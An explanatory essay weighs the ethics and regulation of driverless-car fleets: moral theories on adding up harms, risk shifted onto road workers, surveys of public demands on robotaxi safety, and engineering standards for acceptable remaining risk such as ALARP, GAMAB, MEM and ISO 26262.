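John Taurek raised a more radical objection in his 1977 paper "Should the Numbers Count?". He imagines having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. In his view, five deaths are not five times as bad for anybody, because each person loses only one life.

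On this view, reducing injuries from 1,000 to 180 is not in itself a reason to deploy the fleet. Few people accept this when the numbers are large. A rescue service that tossed a coin to decide whether to save a boat with one passenger or a ferry with 800 would seem to neglect the 800.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is less extreme. It holds that an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). Each person can object only on their own behalf, so a million weak objections do not add up to one strong one. For example, we should save Ann from a fatal illness even if it means leaving any number of other people with mild headaches. Scanlon does allow numbers to break a tie between equally serious harms.

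The main benefit claimed for driverless cars is fewer injuries, and an injury to a driver matters as much as a similar injury to a road worker. If the only benefit were convenience, it could not outweigh one worker's death, however many passengers enjoyed being able to read on the way to work.

Refusing to add up harms also creates problems. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that many of contractualism's principles in effect add up harms, and that the rest work only in rare cases. If applied to ordinary activities that carry some risk, she says, the remaining principles would rule out all action. Human driving would be among the first activities prohibited, since it kills tens of thousands of Americans a year and many trips bring each driver only a small benefit.

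### Judging by prior risk or by final outcome

One way for contractualists to avoid this result is to compare people's risks before anyone is hurt. The philosopher Johann Frick defends this approach with an example that Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children unless we give all of them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
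- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die, but nobody knows which.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 whose names we already know.

Suppose a healthy life counts as 10, a life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. Vaccine 1 then gives each child 8, and Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. If Ann were the only child, we would choose Vaccine 2 for her. The same is true of every other child, so Frick thinks we should choose it for all of them. We could tell the parents of any child who died that we had done what was best for that child, given what we knew.

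Vaccine 3 is different because we could not say that to the 1,000 named children. On the prior-risk view, Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 is worst.

Under the final-outcome view, we instead compare how badly off the worst-off person will end up. Some children will almost certainly die with Vaccine 2, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so this view favours Vaccine 1. Scanlon originally took this approach but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

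For the driverless fleet, the views disagree in a different place. Compare deployment everywhere with keeping human drivers, first if the remaining 180 injuries are spread evenly over the population and then if 30 of them fall on the 10,000 road workers:

| Way of judging | Everyone's risk falls by 82% | Road workers' risk triples |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Deploy | Deploy |
| Prior risk | Deploy | Keep human drivers |
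| Final outcome, with numbers to break ties | Deploy | Deploy |
| Final outcome, with numbers ignored | No preference | No preference |

If the risk is spread evenly, deployment is in everyone's interest, so the prior-risk view approves it without adding up gains and losses across people. If the workers' risk triples, deployment raises each worker's chance of injury by 2 in 1,000, while keeping human drivers would deny everyone else a reduction of only about 0.85 in 1,000 each. The workers have the stronger individual complaint, although there are 99 other people for every worker.

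The final-outcome view gives no special weight to the workers as a group. Someone ends up badly hurt with either kind of driver, so the worst individual complaints are equally strong. If numbers can break the tie, 180 injuries are better than 1,000.

The prior-risk view seems to explain what is troubling about the example, but its verdict depends heavily on what we happen to know. Rüger imagines that doctors have identified the 1,000 children whom a vaccine cannot help, and then a computer failure destroys the list. Each child's known risk is now 0.1%, so a vaccine that was unacceptable under the prior-risk view when the list existed becomes acceptable, even though the same number of children will die and their genes have already determined which ones.

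Rüger makes the same point with 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either kill the one hostage in the weak box or disfigure the other 25, lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, under contractualism we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain kills whoever is in the weak box and 9.52 if he disfigures the rest, so on the prior-risk view we should let one person die. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should matter, and recommends an amended version of the final-outcome view instead.

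This would be awkward for regulators. A company that never counted injuries to road workers could say that, as far as anyone knew, deployment had lowered everyone's risk. Counting those injuries would weaken its case for deployment, so the company would have a reason not to count them.

Frick's partial answer is that we can justify a risky vaccine to each child when finding out who is vulnerable would cost too much. A company that already has crash records and could easily sort them by type of victim could not use that excuse. But the excuse might apply to a group that nobody had thought to check. John (2014) similarly concludes in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that the prior-risk view fits many of our intuitions but perhaps not all.

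### Consent and compensation

A common objection to testing and deploying robotaxis on public streets is that pedestrians and road workers, unlike passengers, have not agreed to take part. This cannot settle the matter by itself, because they never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted human drivers either, and requiring everyone's consent would let one resident ban all cars.

The lack of consent matters more for people whose risk has gone up. Most people in the example would probably accept the fleet if asked, since it makes them safer, but the road workers have a good reason to refuse.

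*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers routine activities that are useful to society but expose people to different risks. Frick's justification of Vaccine 2 does not apply to these activities, because the people affected do not all face the same gamble. Paying those who lose out might help. If an injury is equivalent to a loss of $100,000, the workers' extra risk costs each of them $200 a year, or $2 million in total. Avoiding 840 injuries to other people is worth $84 million, so the company or the city could easily afford to pay the workers.

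Such a payment would be fairer than no payment, and charging the company would give it a reason to fix the fault. But money cannot compensate someone who dies, and a worker who cannot refuse the bargain has not consented to it.

A policy can also shift risk from future road users to present ones. Koopman and Widen mention the argument that deploying cars more dangerous than human drivers could be justified if it speeds up development and saves more lives later. Anyone who cares only about total harm over several decades would have to take this seriously. Even the most permissive policy in *The Enemy of Good* requires the cars to be safer than human drivers from the start. Present road users would have a much stronger complaint against a policy that made them less safe for the sake of people who may benefit in 2050 than against that one.

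### Children at crossings

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman uses a thought experiment to argue against judging safety by total deaths alone. In it, every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight, and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he does not expect this to happen, but he thinks the public would not accept it and would be right not to.

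People might object to several things in his example: the victims are children, their risk has risen sharply, the cars break the law, and the pattern looks easy to stop. These are worth separating because the increase in children's risk explains less of the objection than one might expect.

If there are 50 million schoolchildren, each would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in this way each year, or about 0.26% over 13 years of school. At 40,000 deaths a year in a population of 340 million, the average person today has about a 0.94% chance of dying on the road over 80 years. So if these rates stayed the same, a newborn would be more than three times as likely to die on the road in today's world as in Koopman's. If applied to whole lives, the prior-risk view could favour Koopman's world, even after allowing for the extra years of life that a child loses.

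Most people would still be appalled, most likely because the deaths look so preventable. The government could ban driverless cars from school zones, or limit them to walking pace there, and still save nearly all of the 30,000 lives, so the premise that no other option lowers harm more would be false. To test whether total deaths should determine the choice, we would have to imagine that nothing could protect these children without bringing back the other 30,000 deaths. Many people would find that choice much harder.

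A second example from Koopman is a better test. In it, affluent robotaxi passengers have no risk of dying, but the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. If pedestrians account for 7,500 of today's 40,000 deaths, and everyone else on the road becomes perfectly safe, total deaths fall to 22,500, all of them pedestrians. Everyone spends part of their life as a child, but someone who can never afford a robotaxi may bear the higher risk for life and get little in return.

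Koopman and Widen quote Goodall making a similar point about a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Koopman's claim is often about what the public will accept, which is different from what is right. But the pedestrians in this example would have a legitimate complaint even if everyone else accepted the car.

### The airbags of the 1990s

Airbags transferred risk in this way. American rules in the early 1990s required them to protect an unbelted adult man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash, so carmakers designed them to inflate with great force. That force could kill a small child sitting close to the dashboard, or a baby in a rear-facing seat, in a minor crash that either would otherwise have survived.

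NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. It also attributed nearly 300 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to the airbags, and most of those killed were children. In 1997 Elisa Braver and colleagues at IIHS estimated that passenger airbags reduced deaths among front-seat passengers overall but raised the risk of death in a frontal crash by about a third for children under ten.

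Regulators kept airbags, which had a net benefit, but also acted to reduce the deaths they caused. They told parents to put children in the back seat, which worked like restricting an autonomous system's operating domain. In 1997 they changed the crash test so that carmakers could fit less powerful airbags. Later rules required systems that switch off the airbag or inflate it more gently when a child is in front. Deaths from airbags became very rare, and adults seem to have lost little protection.

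The early airbags were therefore better than no airbags but worse than another design engineers could have built. If regulators had compared them only with having no airbags, they would have had no reason to ask for the redesign.

Robotaxis differ from airbags in two relevant ways. Parents could protect a child from the airbag by moving the child to the back seat, but road workers can't avoid robotaxis by working somewhere else. Redesigned airbags also reached the road mostly in new cars, so older cars remained dangerous for years, whereas Waymo can update its whole fleet in less than two weeks. A company that can make repairs so quickly has less excuse for leaving a known fault unfixed.

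### Permission to deploy and the duty to repair

A regulator deciding whether to allow a fleet should compare it with human drivers and any other realistic option. A company deciding whether to repair a fault should instead compare the current fleet with the same fleet after the repair. In the example, reducing injuries from 1,000 to 180 may be a good reason to allow the cars, but it doesn't justify leaving the work-zone fault alone if fixing it would reduce injuries to 160.

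Under existing law, as Koopman and Widen put it, a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A court considers what a driver did in the particular case, so 40 years of safe driving do not excuse running a red light while drunk. Koopman and Widen think courts should hold a computer driver to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. That standard would not itself stop a company from deploying a car that is safer overall, though the cost of lawsuits might.

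It is harder to say what should happen while engineers work on a repair. Suspending the whole fleet in the example would cause about 16 more injuries a week, because human drivers would take over. Leaving it on the road would cause one extra injury to a road worker every two or three weeks. Keeping the cars out of work zones, if possible, would be better than either.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to pause service while students were getting on and off buses. That would also have had a downside, since many passengers would have gone by human-driven car instead. Fewer passengers would have switched if Waymo had avoided only the streets where buses were stopping, but the district would have had to tell Waymo in time where the buses were.

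A company may also have to choose which fault to repair first. Suppose one repair would halve the 150 injuries to other people, and another would bring the workers' injuries back down from 30 to 10. The first would prevent 75 injuries a year and the second only 20. John discusses this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made well known in public health.

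The first repair would prevent more injuries in total. The reason to do the second one first is that the workers are the only people whom deployment has made less safe. If both repairs took a month, the order would hardly matter. But if the first took two years, the workers would suffer about 40 more injuries over that time than they would have with human drivers, and could fairly ask the city to keep the cars off their stretch of road in the meantime.

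## Why people ask more of machines than of humans

Most people judge an injury caused by a machine differently from one caused by a person, although the arguments about total harm treat the two as equally bad. In surveys, people ask driverless cars to be several times safer than human drivers, and there are several competing psychological explanations for this.

### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

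Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, measured the demand indirectly in a survey of 499 people in China. Each person judged the risks of either human-driven or self-driving traffic, but not both. One item, for example, stated that one person in every 10,000 dies in road crashes each year. Respondents chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers then fitted a line for each group:

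share of people who accept the risk = a − b × log(risk)

Each line gives the risk that a given share of people, such as half, would accept. Dividing the acceptable risk for human driving by the acceptable risk for self-driving gives how many times safer the machine has to be. For deaths, it had to be four to five times safer. Liu cautioned in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that a single survey was "not conclusive".

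In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and reanalysed the Chinese answers. The table shows how many times safer than human drivers self-driving cars had to be, on average.

| Type of harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Interviewers recruited people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so neither sample represents its country. The answers about human driving are another reason not to take the figures literally. Half of the Koreans accepted a yearly risk of death from human-driven traffic of about 1 in 100,000, but the actual risk was more than eight times as high. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times the level that half of respondents accepted. Most respondents presumably travel by road despite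 these risks.

As a check, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 120 other Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. These respondents rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.6 out of 10, the same rating another group had given a human-driven taxi of average safety. A self-driving taxi of average safety had scored 4.0. The results are consistent with people wanting self-driving cars to be five times as safe, but the researchers did not test a taxi that was twice as safe, which might have scored just as high.

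Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride would have to be before they would take it. Half answered for a self-driving Uber or Lyft and half for one with a human driver, on a scale from 0 (as many crashes as the average driver) to 100 (no crashes). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the lowest threshold in RAND's study of early deployment. When the ride was 75% or 90% safer than average, significantly fewer people would accept it from a machine than from a human. The preference seemed to reverse at the lowest level, perhaps because a few enthusiasts would ride in a driverless car whatever its safety record.

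Waymo's cars have a reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. This is more than either the Chinese or the Korean respondents required for injuries, but nobody has shown the same for deaths.

### What polls found in 2025 and 2026

Recent polls mostly measure which driver people prefer or believe to be safer, not how large a safety margin they want. YouGov polled 1,002 American adults in August 2025, and Opinium asked British adults a similar question in April 2026. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) surveyed 1,112 Americans in May.

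| Question | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Which taxi would you choose at equal cost and convenience? (US, 2025) | 78% | 9% |
| Which taxi would you prefer? (UK, 2026) | 71% | 8% |
| Which is safer to ride in, a car driven by an average person or a driverless car? (US, 2026) | 65% | 7% |
| Which is safer to ride in, a car driven by you or a driverless car? (US, 2026) | 72% | 8% |
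| Which is safer to meet at a crosswalk, a car driven by an average person or a driverless car? (US, 2026) | 61% | 11% |

Much of the resistance therefore comes from a belief that the cars are more dangerous, rather than from an unusually strict standard. That belief is probably wrong about Waymo on city streets, but it is harder to call wrong about driverless cars in general because other companies have published too little data.

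Public opinion of driverless cars has not improved as Waymo's record has grown. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 13% of Americans thought roads would be safest if all cars were driverless, down from 18% in 2018 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Of those who had already ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding in one may make people more comfortable, but people who already trust the cars are more likely to try one, so the ride itself may explain only part of the gap.

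### Drivers who think they are better than average

A driver who is much safer than average gains little from a car that is only slightly safer than average. Many people think they drive that safely. In the first survey by Shariff and colleagues, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

Most drivers can be much safer than the average. Suppose that, over some period, 90 of 100 drivers average half a crash each and the other ten average 5.5 each. Together they have 100 crashes, or one per driver. If everyone drove like the 90, crashes would fall by half.

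The researchers' second survey, of 896 Americans, avoided this problem by asking people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, so half of the respondents placed themselves in roughly the safest quarter of drivers, and many of them must be wrong. People who rated themselves as safer drivers also demanded more of driverless cars.

Shariff and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,925 people recruited online to test whether the inflated self-image causes the demand. They told half the participants that most people overrate themselves, and gave driving as one example. Those participants' average rating of their own safety fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Across the experiment, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than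 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

Overconfidence therefore seems to be a small part of the explanation. In the YouGov poll, too, replacing "an average person" with "you" raised the share of respondents who thought the human was safer by only seven percentage points.

### Losing trust after seeing a machine err

In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied how people react to a machine's mistakes. In one task, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and their errors, some saw a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model,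 even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Seeing the human make larger mistakes did not make participants similarly reluctant to choose the human.

Something similar may have happened after the Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver assistance also made the news that March, so the polls don't show how much either crash contributed.

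People also start with less trust in the machine. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as human drivers are on average. The students rated their trust in the car's driving at 5.4 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for the human's. They also reported much more fear of the car, but only their lower trust statistically explained why they were less accepting of its risk. An experiment with 273 Korean students gave the same result, though fear helped explain why they were less willing to ride in the car. The text had stated that the two were equally safe, so some students probably did not believe it.

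A feeling of control can restore some trust. Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a 2026 survey by the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over a driverless car if something went wrong. However, taking over would not help if the alarm came as late as it did in Tempe.

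### Harm from a safety device

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) proposed that people especially dislike being harmed by something meant to protect them, and called this betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe two of Koehler and Gershoff's experiments. In one, people awarded larger punitive damages to victims of a fire when a smoke alarm had caused it than when a refrigerator had. In the other, people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

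Among 10,000 people, the first vaccine would leave 200 unprotected, while the second would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. If the two kinds of harm are equally serious, people who choose the first vaccine roughly double their risk to avoid a small chance of betrayal. Their choice could also reflect a general dislike of causing harm by acting. The fire experiment is better evidence that people are avoiding betrayal, because an appliance caused the harm in both versions.

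People may not see a robotaxi as a safety device. In the May 2026 YouGov poll, only 17% picked "fewer accidents" as an advantage of driverless taxis, while 45% picked not having to tip. Shariff and colleagues worry that companies could create that expectation themselves. If a company promises to save lives, a death may look like a broken promise as well as an accident. They suggest that the industry has emphasized safety too much in its messages, though they didn't test this with cars.

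### Named and statistical victims

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people will give generously to save one sick girl they have read about, yet hardly react to news that a lower hospital budget will cause more preventable deaths. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

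Later evidence is weaker. A 2016 meta-analysis of such experiments found a very small average effect, and a larger 2023 replication of the 2007 experiment found none. These studies also measured donations rather than reactions to a dangerous technology.

Still, the asymmetry for driverless cars is extreme. By Waymo's estimate, its cars have avoided about 840 injury crashes, but nobody can identify the people who would have been in them, while the victims of actual crashes are known people with families. Koopman imagines a picture of a child on a sled, hit in a crosswalk because the software had never been trained on sleds, and thinks no statistic would counter it. Even an animal's death can have this effect. In October 2025, a Waymo car killed a popular convenience-store cat in San Francisco. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reports that the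 uproar led a city supervisor to demand that county voters get a say in how robotaxis operate.

### When people blame the human more

People sometimes judge a machine less harshly than a human. In "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. One drove, and the other could step in to correct a mistake. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

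Events after the Tempe crash fit this pattern. Both Uber's software and its operator made errors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Criminal law differs from public opinion, though, and the operator's behavior was much worse than an ordinary lapse.

Awad and colleagues worried that if juries blame the nearest human, carmakers may face too little pressure to fix their software. Their finding is compatible with the surveys of how much safety people demand, because it concerns blame after a crash, whereas the surveys measure what risk people would accept beforehand. It applies best to driver assistance and supervised testing, because a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to share the blame.

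### Which reactions are mistakes

Choosing a ride is different from judging a company. A passenger who only wants to get home safely should compare the chances of injury. Refusing the safer car because machine errors are more upsetting is a mistake by that passenger's own standard, as is choosing the less effective vaccine. The participants who rejected a model after seeing it outperform the human also made a mistake, because they had a bonus at stake.

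However, asking for a margin can be sensible when the evidence is uncertain. The IIHS and Waymo estimates for San Francisco differed so much that a claimed advantage of only 10% could easily disappear with another method.

A strong reaction to one failure can also be sound reasoning, because a robotaxi's failure is evidence about every car with the same software. A human driver's crash is mostly evidence about that driver. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of software versions have a defect that makes a car fail in one of every 100 work zones, and that the rest fail in one of every 10,000. If a new version fails in the first work zone it meets, then:

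chance of a defect = (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 84%

The whole fleet's expected failure rate is now about 14 times what it was. But if the cars had first driven through 500 work zones without trouble, one failure would leave the chance of a defect at only about 3.5%. People are therefore right to react strongly to a failure in conditions where the fleet has little experience. The same reaction would usually be excessive after one ordinary collision on city streets, where Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

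Regulators already reason this way. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA's investigation included how the company's cars are meant to behave around schools in general, as SlashGear's *'Horrifying Wake Up Call'* reports. California's freeway ban also extended well beyond Highway 101, where the encounters mentioned in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) took place.

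Anger at the maker can be reasonable too. Because a company can repair its whole fleet, pressure on it may prevent many future failures. Anger is most justified when the company knew about the fault. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some of Waymo's problems, such as illegally passing school buses, have continued after a software fix. The larger damages against the smoke-alarm maker may make sense for a similar reason, if they push companies to take more care with products people rely on for protection.

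Knowing a victim's name does not help us estimate how often such crashes happen, but a well-documented case can reveal a cause that is hard to see in totals, as it did when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

### Waymo's prediction about a first death

At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in late October 2025, the journalist Kirsten Korosec asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot if self-driving cars had lowered road deaths but a Waymo was involved in a fatal crash. "I think that society will," Mawakana answered, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the challenge was ensuring society holds companies to a high enough standard, and that Waymo plans for "when" such a crash happens, not "whether".

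The Daily Dot reported that many people found the remark callous. In Witherite Law Group's *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*, the firm's founder, Amy Witherite, called it "deeply disturbing" that a business would present human death as acceptable for the sake of innovation. Her firm has an interest in the subject, and the criticism is partly unfair. Mawakana was answering a question by predicting how people would react, and she had also said that companies must earn the right to be on the road by being open about safety. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, criticized the company more specifically, telling Baron that Waymo was "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding so fast with so little local control.

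Nothing since then has really tested her prediction. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal collisions, and the company was not considered at fault in any of them. The Santa Monica crash caused only minor injuries, yet California's Teamsters union, which also opposes replacing drivers with AI, called on the state to suspend Waymo's license. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) concluded that it was still unclear whether Waymo could persuade the public to accept a few such accidents.

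Whether people would accept a death involving a self-driving car probably depends on how it happened. Koopman expects them to have little sympathy for the excuse that a situation was "rare" if they think an ordinary driver would have coped with it. Many might accept a death like the one in Dallas, where an SUV threw a man into a Waymo car. They would be much less likely to accept a Waymo car killing a road worker in a closed lane, after the company's cars had already driven into such lanes several times.

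## Standards for acceptable remaining risk

Regulators have to decide whether to license a driverless fleet before they know how people would react to a death it caused. Engineers and courts first developed most of the rules for deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable for workplaces and railways. These rules lead to different conclusions about a fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do but keeps driving into closed work zones, because some apply to total harm and others to each hazard separately.

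### As low as reasonably practicable

The rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British workplace law. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer has to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The employer may leave it in place only if the expense and effort would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

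Suppose a repair to a driverless fleet would prevent 20 injuries to road workers a year. If each injury is valued at $100,000, the repair is worth $2 million a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the company could refuse to spend $3 million a year on it. The law does not set the multiple of the benefit above which a cost is grossly disproportionate, but if a regulator uses three, the company has to make the repair unless it costs more than $6 million a year.

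As a guideline, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The principle of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) matters most between these limits. Koopman and Widen cite similar thresholds from the Chinese survey on self-driving cars. A car four or five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but would have to be about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

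A machine can satisfy ALARP and still be less safe than the people it replaces. Suppose human drivers would injure 1,000 people a year and a driverless fleet injures 1,200, but its engineers have already made every improvement they can at a proportionate cost. The fleet passes if nobody's risk is above the upper limit. Cancelling the service would also reduce the risk, but regulators usually apply ALARP to an activity that somebody has already decided to carry out.

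### At least as good as the existing system

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new railway's total risk to be no higher than that of a comparable existing railway. "Globally" means that lower risk in one part of the system can offset extra risk in another. For example, safer signals can make up for riskier platform doors.

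This rule sets a low standard when the existing system is bad. For example, the forceful airbags of the early 1990s would have passed because they were better than no airbags. Burton and McDermid (2023) also note in *Closing the gaps* that the rule works only where data on the existing system are available. A delivery robot on the pavement replaces a van on the road, so there may be no record of how often a comparable machine hits pedestrians on the pavement.

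### Minimum endogenous mortality

Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, is a German rule that limits how much a new system can add to anyone's risk of dying. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A person may encounter many technical systems, so each may add only a twentieth of this:

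limit = (2 / 10,000) / 20 = 1 death per 100,000 people per year

The rule does not account for what the new system replaces, so it can be much too strict. About 40,000 of 340 million Americans die on the road each year, or 12 per 100,000. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and cut deaths by 82%, 7,200 people would still die each year, or 2.1 per 100,000. That is twice the limit, so a regulator who followed the rule would reject a change that saved 32,800 lives a year.

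The limit can also be much too lenient. In a city of a million people, it is ten deaths a year if everyone is equally exposed. A small fleet that drove 100 million miles and killed nine people in a year would meet it, although human drivers would have killed about one person over that distance.

### Positive risk balance

A positive risk balance means that a system causes less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. The term comes from the rules for automated driving that the German transport ministry's ethics commission published in 2017. The second rule is that governments should license automated systems only if the systems are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. Koopman and Widen summarize this as being no worse than human drivers, but the commission's wording requires an improvement.

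The balance depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Suppose human drivers average one death per 100 million miles on turnpikes, five on other roads and three overall. A fleet that drives only on turnpikes and has two deaths per 100 million miles would have a death rate a third below the overall human average but twice that of human drivers on the same roads.

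Even with the right baseline, a total can hide a pattern in the deaths. In Koopman's thought experiment about school crossings, the net number of lives saved would be large, but every victim is a child and the deaths look easy to prevent.

The commission meant the balance to be one test among others. Other rules in its report call for protecting vulnerable road users, and under its third rule, residual risks are acceptable only if they are technologically unavoidable. A work-zone failure is avoidable if the company can keep its cars off that road. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that carmakers have mostly adopted the balance and paid less attention to these other rules.

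### Absence of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, two international standards for road vehicles, define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as when the camera works but the software fails to recognize a row of traffic cones.

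Koopman and Widen explain that, in practice, engineers list the hazards, assess each one and reduce its risk until it is no longer unreasonable. The engineers do not have to add up the risks that remain. In Koopman's example of a heavy tail, a car has 100,000 rare kinds of failure. An engineer could reasonably accept any one of them, but together they make the car fail often.

In another of Koopman's examples, every car in a city drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Young drivers miss subtle signs of danger and rely too much on quick reactions, so the roads could become much more dangerous. But investigators might find no specific defect to repair, and without one they could not identify an unreasonable risk.

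The standards also don't set a number for acceptable remaining risk. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for situations that expose a car's weaknesses and argue that few remain undiscovered, but Burton and McDermid note that the standard gives no guidance on how few is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends adding up the risks but lets the people who write the safety case define what counts as acceptable.

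### Several conditions instead of one total

A positive risk balance can hide a dangerous pattern, and an absence of unreasonable hazards can hide a high total. Koopman and Widen therefore propose that a driverless car should have to meet all of these conditions:

- It has a positive risk balance compared with human drivers in similar conditions, in cars with similar safety equipment.
- It transfers as little risk as possible between groups, and none on balance to vulnerable or disadvantaged people.
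- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent for a human, and it is good at avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes would cause.
- Its makers follow the industry's safety standards.
- None of its behaviors poses an unreasonable risk, or a risk that its makers could practicably reduce further.
- Its makers deal with ethical concerns such as openness and accountability, and do not use test drivers to shield themselves from blame.

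A very good result on one condition cannot make up for failing another. Koopman compares this to people in a sealed room, who cannot survive without water however much air they have. He borrows the approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that decision-makers should look for an option that is good enough in every important respect instead of maximizing one number.

Under the condition on negligence, a company must still count crashes for which someone else was to blame. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The driver behind gets the blame every time, but the robotaxis may be braking for no visible reason. A company should therefore have to show fewer crashes in total as well as fewer that were its own fault.

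It is less clear how to count a fleet's offenses. Koopman suggests ruling out behavior for which a human driver could lose their license, but admits that this is complicated when thousands of cars effectively share one driver. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drives about as much as 16,000 people who each drive 13,000 miles a year. Almost any fleet of that size would soon lose its license if regulators treated it as one driver, but hardly any would if they divided its offenses among 16,000 drivers. It would be fairer to compare the fleet's rate of each offense per mile with the human rate, but nobody routinely measures how often people drive into closed lanes.

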